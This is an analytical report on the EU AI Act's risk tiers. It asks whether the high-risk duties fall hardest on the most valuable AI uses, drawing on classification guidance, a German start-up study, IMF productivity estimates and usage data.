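# Do risk-tiered AI rules fall hardest on the most valuable applications?

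## How tiered AI rules work and what the claim says

A risk-tiered law sorts products or uses into tiers by how dangerous they are and imposes heavier duties on the more dangerous tiers. Medical device law has worked this way for decades. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the same method to artificial intelligence across most of the civilian economy.

Critics of the Act object that its strictest tier of permitted uses covers medicine, credit, hiring and the safety of power and water supplies, where AI could do more good than almost anywhere else. They argue that the law therefore burdens AI most where society most wants it. Whether the critics are right depends on what the tiers contain, how much the duties cost and how much harm they prevent.

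### Why sort uses by risk

A single rule strict enough for surgical robots would also require the maker of a spam filter to have a safety file and a formal assessment before release, while one lenient enough for spam filters would let a robot's software reach the operating theatre with no AI-specific check. Tiers allow different requirements for different levels of risk, and they let regulators with few staff spend their time on the products most likely to hurt someone. In the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 26*, lawmakers said they aimed to fit the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate.

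The European Commission, the EU's executive, justifies special rules for AI in its overview *AI Act* on the grounds that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision. A person who loses out on a job or a public benefit may therefore be unable to tell whether the treatment was unfair. In its longer question-and-answer page, the Commission adds an economic reason, which is that people and firms that do not trust AI will be slower to use it. If that is right, wider adoption would offset some of the cost of the rules.

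The current text of the Act (available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, without considering benefit. A use that saves many lives and endangers a few can therefore land in the same tier as one that saves nobody and endangers a few. Much of the critics' case is based on this.

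### The four tiers

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring of citizens | Ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applications | Duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbot | Duty to be open about the use of AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filter | No new duties |

Most AI systems sit in the bottom row. The top row lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, on apps that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Large general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, fall under a separate chapter, which regulates them by what they can do rather than what they are used for.

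An AI system can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside check. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. In both cases, classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it.

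### What a high-risk system demands of its maker

Take a firm that sells software for sorting job applications. The firm is the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The employer who buys the software and uses it is the deployer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider will have to:

- run a risk management process that identifies what the software could do to applicants and reduces those risks;
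- train and test it on data that represent the people it will judge, and look for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what happened;
- design it so that a person at the employer's end can understand the ranking, overrule it and switch it off;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system, the standing procedures by which the firm makes sure all this gets done;
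- complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets its legal requirements, and register the system in a public EU database;
- monitor the software after sale, report serious incidents and correct faults.

A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and tell workers about it.

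Garicano, in *The strange Kafka world of the EU*, goes through these duties article by article for a start-up with an AI tutor, and notes that the firm must keep its documentation for ten years and risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. His list gives a good sense of the burden but overstates it in two places. He has the start-up obtain a certificate from a designated authority, but the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, indicates that biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently require an outside assessor, so the tutor's maker would do its own check. He also has the start-up carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Commission describes as a duty for certain deployers: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that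 score credit or price life and health insurance.

The duties are also somewhat flexible. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that a provider need only address risks that it can reasonably reduce or remove, and may stop once the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". A small firm may find that vagueness more worrying than helpful. For such firms, the Act offers harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications from the European standards bodies. A provider that follows them is presumed to have complied.

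### The law in December 2026

Most of the standards for the EU's AI Act are still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. National governments also ran late, and many had not named the authorities that must approve notified bodies, the organisations that carry out outside conformity assessments in the EU.

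Lawmakers therefore postponed the high-risk duties. The amending regulation, or AI Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a delay of a year. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council concede a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they attribute it to the missing standards and the late national authorities, not to the duties themselves.

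The AI Omnibus also narrowed the test for a "safety component" and moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI in Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly, while those duties reach Section B products only as far as each product's own law adopts them. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

No provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so there is no record of what compliance costs or prevents. That record will build slowly even after the rules take effect, because a type and model already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For some years after 2027, many of the high-risk systems in use may never have gone through the Act's checks.

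Anyone judging the critics' claim today has to rely on indirect evidence. Forecasts estimate the cost of duties whose technical content is mostly unwritten. Survey answers come from firms that would gain from lighter rules. Older tiered regimes, above all medical device law in the United States and the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), cover products that often differ from AI software. The device record is still probably the best of the three because it includes several years of real outcomes.

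### Who says the rules hit the wrong uses

Garicano states the claim most plainly. He expects the largest gains from AI that works unsupervised and makes decisions affecting people, and writes that "it is these kinds of AI that the act penalizes most severely", while systems that filter spam or format text are left alone. His rule of thumb that any AI whose decisions affect someone will count as high-risk is too broad, because the Act works from two lists and many consequential decisions are on neither. Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, argues that rules based on how AI is used will cover more and more of it as it improves and spreads into daily life. He describes a Polish doctor who took only a week to build a platform that guides patients after they leave hospital, and which might count as high-risk.

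The best-known figure on this side is Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped much of the EU's current agenda. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech of 16 September, said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. He was worried about the next stage, which covers areas like critical infrastructure and health, and wanted it paused "until we better understand the drawbacks". He preferred to judge systems after release, by the risks they turn out to pose. In the same speech he called AI applications for particular industries more critical than raw computing power, so he evidently thinks much of the value lies in or near the regulated sectors. But he wanted a pause because the drawbacks were not well understood, and he did not say that they outweigh the protection the rules provide.

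Industry had asked for something similar two months earlier, when the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter urging a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025), the request came from the chief executives of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral. In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) complained that companies in healthcare, manufacturing, energy and automotive faced a "double or even triple layer of regulation" because sector law already covered them. These firms would bear the compliance costs, which is a reason for caution about their figures, but it also means they know where the rules overlap.

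Industry got a shorter delay with fixed end dates. The new timetable applies whether or not anyone understands the drawbacks better by then.

### Three claims in one

"The rules fall hardest on the most valuable uses" sounds like one statement. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Value is concentrated in the high-risk tier. The tier's value share, meaning its fraction of all the economic value that AI produces, is larger than its share of the number of uses.
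2. Cost and delay in that tier are larger, relative to the value at stake, than in the lighter tiers.
3. The burden in that tier exceeds the harm that the rules prevent.

An invented example shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose AI produces €100 billion of value a year in some country, before subtracting the harm it does. High-risk uses make up 10% of all uses but produce €40 billion, or 40% of the value, so the first claim holds. Now suppose compliance and delay cost €4 billion in the high-risk tier and €0.6 billion in all the others combined. That is 10% of the value in the high-risk tier and 1% elsewhere, so the second claim also holds.

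The third result is still open because it depends on how much harm the rules prevent, which doesn't affect the first two. If the rules prevent €6 billion of harm in the high-risk tier, the country is €2 billion better off, even though they fall ten times as heavily on its most valuable AI. If they prevent €1 billion, it is €3 billion worse off.

The value and danger of an AI application tend to have the same source, which is the stakes of the decision involved. A spam filter saves a few seconds when it gets a message right, and when it gets one wrong somebody has to dig through a junk folder. A program that reads scans can find a tumour early or miss it. Even a legislator who sorted uses perfectly, and purely by potential harm, would therefore put many of the most valuable ones in the stricter tiers. So the first claim, if true, is roughly what one should expect from well-drawn tiers, and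 by itself it is no evidence against them.

Risk and value are only loosely linked, though. Systems built solely for scientific research fall outside the Act, and they may prove very valuable. "Nudification" apps do serious harm and very little good. How much the high-risk tier overlaps with the valuable uses is an empirical question.

The relevant cost is what a firm bears only because of the rule in question. A maker of surgical equipment that already keeps a risk file under device law should count only the extra pages on AI. The relevant value is social value, which includes benefits that nobody pays the firm for, such as the protection a car's braking system gives pedestrians. Because firms weigh compliance costs against revenue, a fairly modest cost can stop a product whose benefit to society is many times larger. The critics have a point here, and comparing compliance costs with sales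 figures alone would miss it.

People who dispute the critics' claim mostly dispute different parts of it. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act*, argues that the Act does not stifle innovation and that the vast majority of AI systems get no new rules. Meyers likewise expects high-risk uses to be a small minority. Both are counting uses, but the first claim is about value, and a small minority of uses could hold a large part of the value. Meyers recognizes this difficulty. He calls the categories "crude" and points out, for example, that all AI that evaluates learning outcomes counts as high-risk, even where it could do a lot of good.

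Consumer groups dispute the third claim. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* reports their reactions when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC called the plan deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that lobbies for stricter financial regulation, warned that under the wider package, which also loosened data rules, someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Both object that the harm is real and that consumers would bear it, which they can argue without denying that credit scoring is valuable or that the rules are expensive.

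Meyers also writes, drawing on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that factors other than regulation seem to play a much bigger part in Europe's weak growth. If so, all three claims could be true and lighter rules for high-risk AI would still do only a little to close the gap with the United States that worries Draghi.

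## Finding out which uses are classed as high risk

Estimating how much of AI's value falls in the high-risk tier requires knowing which systems are in it. The Act classifies AI systems one at a time, mostly by intended purpose, so the sector in which a tool is used doesn't determine its tier. Two programs on the same hospital computer can fall in different tiers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest guide to which uses are classed as high risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, although the Act required the guidelines by 2 February, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*. The Commission took comments until 23 July, as Osborne Clarke notes, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded,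 gave the end of 2026 as the date for adoption. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on what the Act means. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, which have far more worked examples than the Act.

### The procedure in order

A provider works through four questions:

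1. **Is it an AI system?** The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that adds up a ward's overtime does nothing of the kind, and its maker can stop here.
2. **Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check?** If an Annex I law requires that check, the system is high-risk and the procedure ends.
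3. **Does its intended purpose appear in Annex III?** If it doesn't, the system is outside the high-risk tier.
4. **If it does appear there, does the Article 6(3) exception apply?** This exception releases systems that do only minor or preparatory work.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside check, if it follows harmonised standards. In the draft, the European Commission still counts AI in such products as high-risk, on the grounds that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not decide the tier. Lawmakers took the same view in the preamble to the new toy safety regulation. A toymaker could therefore have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements without dealing with a notified body.

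A system can also be classed as high-risk without being subject to most of the duties. A car's lane-keeping software meets both parts of the Annex I test if it could steer the car into a collision, but vehicle law is listed in Section B of that annex, so the Act's requirements apply to the software only through that law.

Whether a system is high risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its manuals, technical files and advertising. Adding a human check doesn't change the classification, because the European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exemption. A program that ranks job applicants is still high risk even if a recruiter reads every ranking.

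General-purpose tools are harder to classify. Suppose a firm advertises an assistant for any office task, and its materials don't consistently rule out screening job applicants. The European Commission would treat that high-risk use as part of the intended purpose, particularly if the assistant can screen applicants and customers can be expected to try it. Forbidding the use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. A deployer who uses an ordinary assistant for a listed purpose can also take on the provider's duties. If this part of the draft survives, the high-risk tier may be much larger than the list in Annex III suggests, because many assistants are marketed for nearly any task.

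### Safety components after the AI Omnibus

Many AI systems in regulated products are parts of a larger product, such as a lift or a boiler. They are high-risk only if they are safety components. Under the original Act, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

The AI Omnibus narrowed the safety function test. As Orrick explains, a component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The amended law also excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as assisting the user, improving performance or making a service more efficient. But a component whose failure would endanger human health and safety still qualifies, whatever its maker intended.

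This probably changes less than industry hoped. The draft guidelines quote the old definition, but the European Commission was already interpreting "safety function" in nearly the same way as the amended law and excluding comfort, convenience and efficiency. Its example is a household gas appliance. AI that adjusts the burner to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide. AI that plans heating times around the family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold for an evening or increase the bill. The amended law should not change either classification.

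The Commission classes several other efficiency tools as high risk because of what happens when they fail. These include a lift controller that times the closing of the doors and a farm system that decides where to spray chemicals and might overlook somebody standing nearby. A farm robot that only forecasts yields is not classed as high risk. Manufacturers have mainly gained certainty from the AI Omnibus, because the exclusion for convenience and efficiency features is now in the law itself.

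The change to the definition of a component doesn't help software that is itself the regulated product, such as a program that diagnoses disease. Much of the medical AI that the critics have in mind is of this kind.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) applies only to systems that match a use in Annex III. It offers no help to AI in medical devices or other Annex I products. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

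- a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders or spotting duplicates;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of a manager's completed promotion report;
- finding patterns in past decisions, such as odd swings in a teacher's grading, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- preparing for an assessment, such as looking up the legal provisions that a benefits official will need.

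The European Commission wants exceptions to the high-risk classification read narrowly. A program that sorts school applications by grade level qualifies for an exception. A program does not qualify if it ranks the documents in a file or labels them "useful" and "less useful", because that shapes the decision.

A system that profiles people can never use the exception, and profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance, health, finances, reliability or behaviour. This excludes most of the hiring and consumer credit products that critics worry about, because they are designed to evaluate individuals. The exception mainly helps software for tasks surrounding the decision, such as translation, transcription, search and filing.

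The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system, as Lewis Silkin points out, so an authority can later find the claim and challenge it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that leaving risk assessment to providers and deployers invites "risk hacking", in which firms adjust whatever is measured until their system looks harmless. The draft closes some gaps. It treats the four conditions as a complete list, so a provider can't argue that a system is safe for some other reason. It also assesses linked modules, and AI agents that work together, as one system, so a firm can't split a hiring tool into parts that each look harmless.

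Nobody knows how many providers will use the exception. If many do, the burden would be lighter than it appears from Annex III, and fewer systems would go through the checks that the consumer groups want.

### Three tools from one hospital

A hospital might buy a scan reader, a shift planner and a note-taking assistant. The first question is whether these are AI systems, and all three are, because they infer their outputs from data.

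**The scan reader** marks possible tumours on CT images for a radiologist to look at. It is a medical device in its own right, so under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), whether it is high-risk depends only on whether a notified body must approve it. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* puts the threshold for that approval at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the MDR's four main classes. Software that helps to diagnose cancer is in Class IIa or higher, so the scan reader is high-risk. Neither the radiologist's review nor Article 6(3) exempts it.

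**The shift planner** assigns nurses to wards. It isn't a product under Annex I, so the provider checks Annex III, whose employment section covers AI that allocates tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Whether this covers the planner depends on the data it uses. If it matches expected patient numbers with nurses' stated availability and qualifications, it is outside the listed use and needs no exception. The European Commission gives the similar example of assigning work to people who hold a forklift permit.

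Now suppose the supplier adds a reliability score, based on punctuality, missed shifts and how often each nurse turns down an offer, and gives the best-scoring nurses first choice. The planner then closely resembles a retail scheduler that the Commission places in the high-risk tier. It now evaluates individual workers in a way that affects their pay and prospects, and because it profiles them, it cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). Adding the score has moved the planner from the lightest treatment to the heaviest, though it still does the same job for the hospital.

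**The note-taking assistant** transcribes a conversation and drafts a summary. If a doctor uses it to record an ordinary consultation, it is probably neither a medical device nor a listed use. That changes if a hospital social worker uses it in an interview to find out whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded long-term care. Annex III lists evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and the summary is used in that evaluation. The Commission considers almost the same case and allows the exception if the official is present in the conversation and can check the summary.

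A software update could move the assistant out of the lower tier. If the assistant began to suggest diagnoses, it would probably become a medical device and be classed as high risk, like the scan reader. If it began to recommend whether the patient should get the care, it would be evaluating the case, and the exception would no longer cover it.

### The mistake of treating a sector as a tier

The most common error in this debate is to call a whole sector high-risk. Health care, for example, isn't one of the eight areas in Annex III. Hospital software is classed as high-risk through device law, or because it does something listed under another heading, such as deciding on access to public services or managing staff. The examples in the draft show how finely the European Commission divides one sector. The table excludes tools that are medical devices, which are covered by Annex I.

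| Tool | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency | Yes | Emergency triage is a listed use |
| Estimates recovery times to plan the use of beds | No | Not a listed use |
| Schedules medical appointments | No | Not a listed use |
| Checks who is eligible for a mammogram and invites them | Yes | It evaluates access to a health service |
| Identifies people who may need preventive care | No | It doesn't decide who is eligible, as long as nobody uses its output to rank or exclude people |
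| Summarises medical reports for a benefits official | No | Listed use, but Article 6(3) applies |

Similarly, in banking, a program that scores a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not.

The error matters for the critics' claim because most forecasts of AI's value are broken down by sector. Putting a whole health care forecast in the high-risk tier means counting the savings from better appointment booking and faster note-taking as value under heavy regulation, though most of those savings come from uses outside that tier. Treating all of retail as low risk would be the opposite mistake, because a retailer that uses AI to choose staff or rate their performance is using high-risk systems.

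### How large the tier is

The two most discussed estimates of the high-risk share seem to conflict. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, found a share of 25.4%. The Bavarian digital ministry funded the Munich non-profit's study through a programme that helps smaller firms and public bodies comply with the Act.

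The researchers started with 628 young companies from the institute's directory of German AI start-ups. They used a language model with web search to collect descriptions of what each firm sells, yielding 2,451 use cases. Five language models then classified every use case under the Act and gave reasons. A majority vote set the tier, with ties going to the lower one. Two reviewers checked the results and overruled the models where they disagreed with them. The researchers then gave each firm the tier of its riskiest use.

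They could not classify 69 firms. The other 559 divided as follows:

| Tier of the firm's riskiest use | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low risk | 270 | 48.3% |

The models alone would have put 197 firms, or 35%, in the high-risk tier. Human reviewers removed 55 of them and added none. The models may have missed no high-risk firms, or the reviewers may have overlooked some, since they could see the models' answers and it is easier to spot a doubtful label than a missing one. The institute reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, but because the reviewers saw the tool's answers, that figure measures how often they accepted its labels.

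The Commission's estimate is a share of applications, while the institute's figure is a share of firms, each judged by its riskiest use. A company with one high-risk product and three harmless ones therefore counts as high risk in the institute's figure, so the institute's data don't support its conclusion that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups".

The firms had about four use cases each on average, so the share of uses that are high-risk could be much lower than the share of high-risk firms. If every firm had exactly four uses and each high-risk firm had just one high-risk use, a quarter of a quarter of all uses would be high-risk, or about 6%. If all four of their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The true figure is somewhere between, as is most of the Commission's range. The institute classified every use case, so it could presumably calculate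 the share of uses directly, but the study reports only the share of firms.

The study also doesn't consider whether any use might qualify for the exception in Article 6(3), because the researchers had no official guidance on it at the time. Applying the exception would probably remove some of the 142 firms from the count. The number is limited because the exception excludes systems that profile people, and firms whose AI is high-risk through Annex I can't use it at all.

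The populations also differ. The Commission estimated the share of all AI applications, under a draft law that did not yet include the exception. The institute looked at companies less than ten years old that had AI at the core of their business or used it significantly. These companies had applied to join the directory or had been nominated, mainly by venture capital funds and technology companies. An established manufacturer that uses AI to forecast orders isn't in the sample. If start-ups are more likely than established firms to build tools for diagnosis or hiring, their high-risk share will be higher than that of the whole economy.

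Since the researchers finished, the AI Omnibus has also changed the classification rules somewhat by narrowing the safety component test, and it has moved machinery to Section B. The researchers did not expect the Omnibus to affect their results much, because they understood it to change only dates. Neither change is likely to shift the total by much, but a few robotics firms may now face lighter duties than the study implies.

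The 69 unclassified firms add more uncertainty, since the high-risk share of the 628 would be 23% if none of them were high-risk and 34% if all were. Many were hard to classify because their websites left out a necessary detail. One firm sells software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, which might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a regulated product or in critical infrastructure. Another tracks human movement on video for sports clubs and clinics, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it can also identify the people it films. The firms themselves should usually find such questions easier to answer, but the answer can depend on where a customer installs the product.

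So a quarter is a reasonable estimate of how many German AI start-ups have at least one product that might be high-risk, but not of the share of AI uses in the high-risk tier. Nobody has refuted the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% for that share, but nobody seems to have tested it properly either.

The study is more useful for showing where the high-risk firms are. Among the 369 companies the researchers could assign to an industry, high-risk firms were concentrated in health, where many make medical devices, and in transport, where some work on autonomous driving. A third cluster sold products to every industry, typically software for human resources. When the researchers sorted products by business function, human resources again stood out, although that group had only 17 entries. Production and research had high shares of low-risk systems.

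The pattern partly supports the critics, because health and transport are among the fields where they expect AI to do the most good. But the Act itself will burden developers of self-driving cars, who come under Section B, less than makers of diagnostic software, who must meet its requirements as well as the MDR's.

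## Measuring where the economic value lies

The critics' first claim is about the high-risk tier's share of economic value, which nobody has measured directly. A count of high-risk firms doesn't measure what their products are worth. Statistical offices classify the economy by industry and occupation, but the Act classifies software by intended purpose, and converting between the two classifications takes a lot of guessing.

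Indirect evidence comes from productivity forecasts, investment in AI companies, records of what people use AI for, and benefits that don't appear in company accounts. Any estimate then has to be compared with the tier's share of uses, which the Commission puts at 5% to 15%.

### Projected productivity gains

Forecasts of AI's total effect vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites ten-year estimates ranging from less than 0.7% for productivity in the United States to more than 35% for GDP in advanced economies. More unusually, the paper also calculates how much smaller Europe's gain would be if the AI Act held back the work it affects. That result can be used to work out how much of the gain comes from that work.

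Their model, which they took from the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies three quantities:

- **exposure**, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, weighted by wages;
- **the adoption rate**, the share of exposed tasks in which AI is cheap enough to be worth using;
- **the cost saving**, the fraction by which AI lowers the total cost of those tasks.

For the United States, Acemoglu put exposure at 19.9%, adoption at 23% and the cost saving at about 15%, which multiply to roughly 0.7%. The 15% comes from experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Acemoglu scaled that down because labour accounts for just over half of output.

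Misch and colleagues lowered the average adoption rate to 18% for Europe, where wages are lower and speeding up a worker's task therefore saves less money. But they were more optimistic than Acemoglu about what AI can do. Their preferred scenario counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, including with some tools that had not yet been built. They estimate that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by about 1.1% over five years. That gain implies exposure of roughly 40%, about twice Acemoglu's figure.

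*The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), the IMF's note for a meeting of EU finance ministers in September, still put the gain at around 1%. That may well be too low, because the adoption rate comes from a study that assumed each firm would build and run its own AI system, at a typical cost of two to three million dollars. Many firms now rent AI from a supplier instead. In an alternative scenario with rented AI, Misch and colleagues put European adoption at 75%, which would make the gain about four times as large. Cheaper AI raises the gain from nearly every kind of task, so it should change the high-risk tier's share much less than the total.

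To gauge the effect of regulation, Misch and colleagues identified the tasks and occupations that the AI Act might affect, halved their exposure and reran the model. Europe's gain fell by about 15%.

The model is linear in exposure, so halving a task's exposure halves the gain from that task and doesn't change the gain from others. If the affected tasks account for a share *s* of the total gain, halving their exposure reduces the total by *s*/2. A 15% fall therefore implies that *s* is about 30%.

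If AI adds €11 billion to an economy that produces €1,000 billion a year, the gain is 1.1%. If €3.3 billion of that comes from the affected tasks, halving their exposure removes €1.65 billion and reduces the gain to a little over 0.9%, a loss of about 0.17 percentage points.

The 15% estimate rests on an assumption about how far the Act would discourage the use of AI, because Misch and colleagues had no data on this. They assumed that the Act would halve exposure in the affected tasks, which they considered a reasonable midpoint between no effect and a complete stop, and they describe the calculation as illustrative. If the duties reduced exposure in those tasks by only a tenth, the gain would fall by 3%, or 0.03 percentage points. If they stopped the use of AI in those tasks altogether, the gain would fall by 30%, or 0.33 points.

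The 30% share doesn't depend on that choice, because a larger or smaller cut would have reduced the gain in proportion. But the share depends on which tasks the economists counted, and they counted too many for a measure of the high-risk tier.

Some of those tasks are included because of a different part of the Act, the rules for the largest general-purpose models. Misch and colleagues assumed that these rules would discourage firms from using AI for "hard" tasks, Acemoglu's label for work such as diagnosing and treating a patient, as opposed to coding or summarising. Diagnosis would often be in the high-risk tier anyway, but a task can be hard without matching anything in Annex I or Annex III.

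The economists also reduced exposure for whole occupations that include high-risk tasks. This makes the same mistake as treating a whole sector as one risk tier, because it counts a recruiter's emails and meeting notes as high-risk when only the ranking of applicants is.

The 30% figure may also be too high because Misch and colleagues used the same cost saving for all tasks. Acemoglu also tested a version in which AI reduces labour costs by 7% in hard tasks and 27% in easy ones. If every affected task were hard, this alone would lower those tasks' share of the gain from 30% to about 10%. AI models have improved a great deal since Acemoglu chose the 7% in 2024, so it probably understates what they can now save. Still, 30% is best taken as a ceiling on the high-risk tier's share of labour savings.

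Laws other than the AI Act also affect this work. When Misch and colleagues halved exposure in occupations that require a licence or formal qualification under national law, the gain again fell by around 15%. Halving exposure in three data-heavy sectors to account for privacy law reduced it by 10%. With the AI Act's effect included, the three reductions add up to about 40%, but applying them together lowered the gain by somewhat less, so some work must be subject to more than one set of rules. For example, removing the AI Act's duties from a doctor's software would leave the rules on who may practise medicine in place.

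The model leaves out new industries and faster research, which could matter more in the long run than cheaper office work. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that new commercial knowledge produced with AI could raise US labour productivity growth by one percentage point a year. That would add up to about 5% after five years, several times the gain in their own model, though they expect Europe to benefit less. Their example of faster research is drug development. Because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, much of this value would fall outside the high-risk tier, so including it would reduce the tier's share.

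### Where investors have put their money

Investors fund companies they expect to earn money, so the funding of AI start-ups is a rough guide to their expected private value. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's study, which classified German start-ups by their riskiest use, also reports the average capital raised by firms in each tier. Multiplying each average by the number of firms in that tier gives the totals below.

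| Tier of riskiest use | Firms | Average funding | Implied total | Share of firms | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 142 | €7.16m | €1,017m | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | €8.73m | €1,283m | 26.3% | 33.5% |
| Low risk | 270 | €5.66m | €1,528m | 48.3% | 39.9% |

High-risk firms make up 25% of the firms and hold about 27% of the funding, so funding is barely concentrated among them. The average high-risk firm had raised 26% more than the average low-risk firm, but the average firm with transparency duties had raised even more. Nearly half of the firms with transparency duties build generative AI.

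The totals are based on the assumption that the institute had funding data for the same proportion of firms in every tier. It clearly lacked data for many firms, since the amounts it gives for each German state add up to only €2.56 billion, two thirds of the €3.83 billion in the table. High-risk firms would hold about 32% of the smaller sum if the institute had data on 80% of them, and about 22% if it had data on 55%. Its separate breakdown for the five states with the most start-ups doesn't require this assumption and puts the high-risk share of funding at roughly 30%.

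A few companies also dominate the averages. The median firm in each tier had raised only €1.4 million to €2.4 million. One more €200 million funding round for a firm in a lighter tier would reduce the high-risk tier's share of funding to about 25% and eliminate the gap between its share of funding and its share of firms.

The data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they miss more than two years of very fast growth in AI investment. But later data could be a worse guide to value, because if the high-risk rules deter investors, funding in that tier would be lower even if its applications were valuable. This effect was presumably smaller in 2024, although investors had known about the proposal since 2021.

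Funding has other faults as a measure of value. A company developing a diagnostic device may have to raise money for years of clinical studies before its first sale, while a company selling a writing tool can start charging customers within months. Even if both expected the same profit, the device company could raise much more, which would make the high-risk tier look more valuable than it is. On the other hand, funding can understate the value of applications that benefit people other than the customer, because investors have no reason to pay for those benefits. The data also cover only start-ups, and much of the AI in cars, factories and hospital equipment comes from established manufacturers that finance it from their own revenue.

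### What people use AI for

Usage records at least show what people do with AI today, rather than what economists or investors expect. For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, but that figure excludes Claude Code, the company's separate programming tool.

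Programming makes up a larger share of usage when Anthropic sorts it by occupation. Computer and mathematical work then accounts for about 30%, although only 4% of American employees have such jobs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a similar 35% for coding in February 2026. Personal conversations make up about 35% of usage on weekdays and almost half at weekends, when more people ask about their health or their investments.

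Very little of this looks high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list writing code, drafting reports or explaining a tax form. But the categories can hide sensitive uses, since a "document" might be a shortlist of job applicants. And if the final guidelines keep the Commission's broad reading of intended purpose, much ordinary writing and administration could be classed as high-risk, along with the general-purpose assistants people use for it.

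Conversations with one company's chatbot are also a skewed sample of AI use. They leave out nearly all the specialised software that reads scans, steers vehicles or scores loans, which is the AI that critics of the Act care about most.

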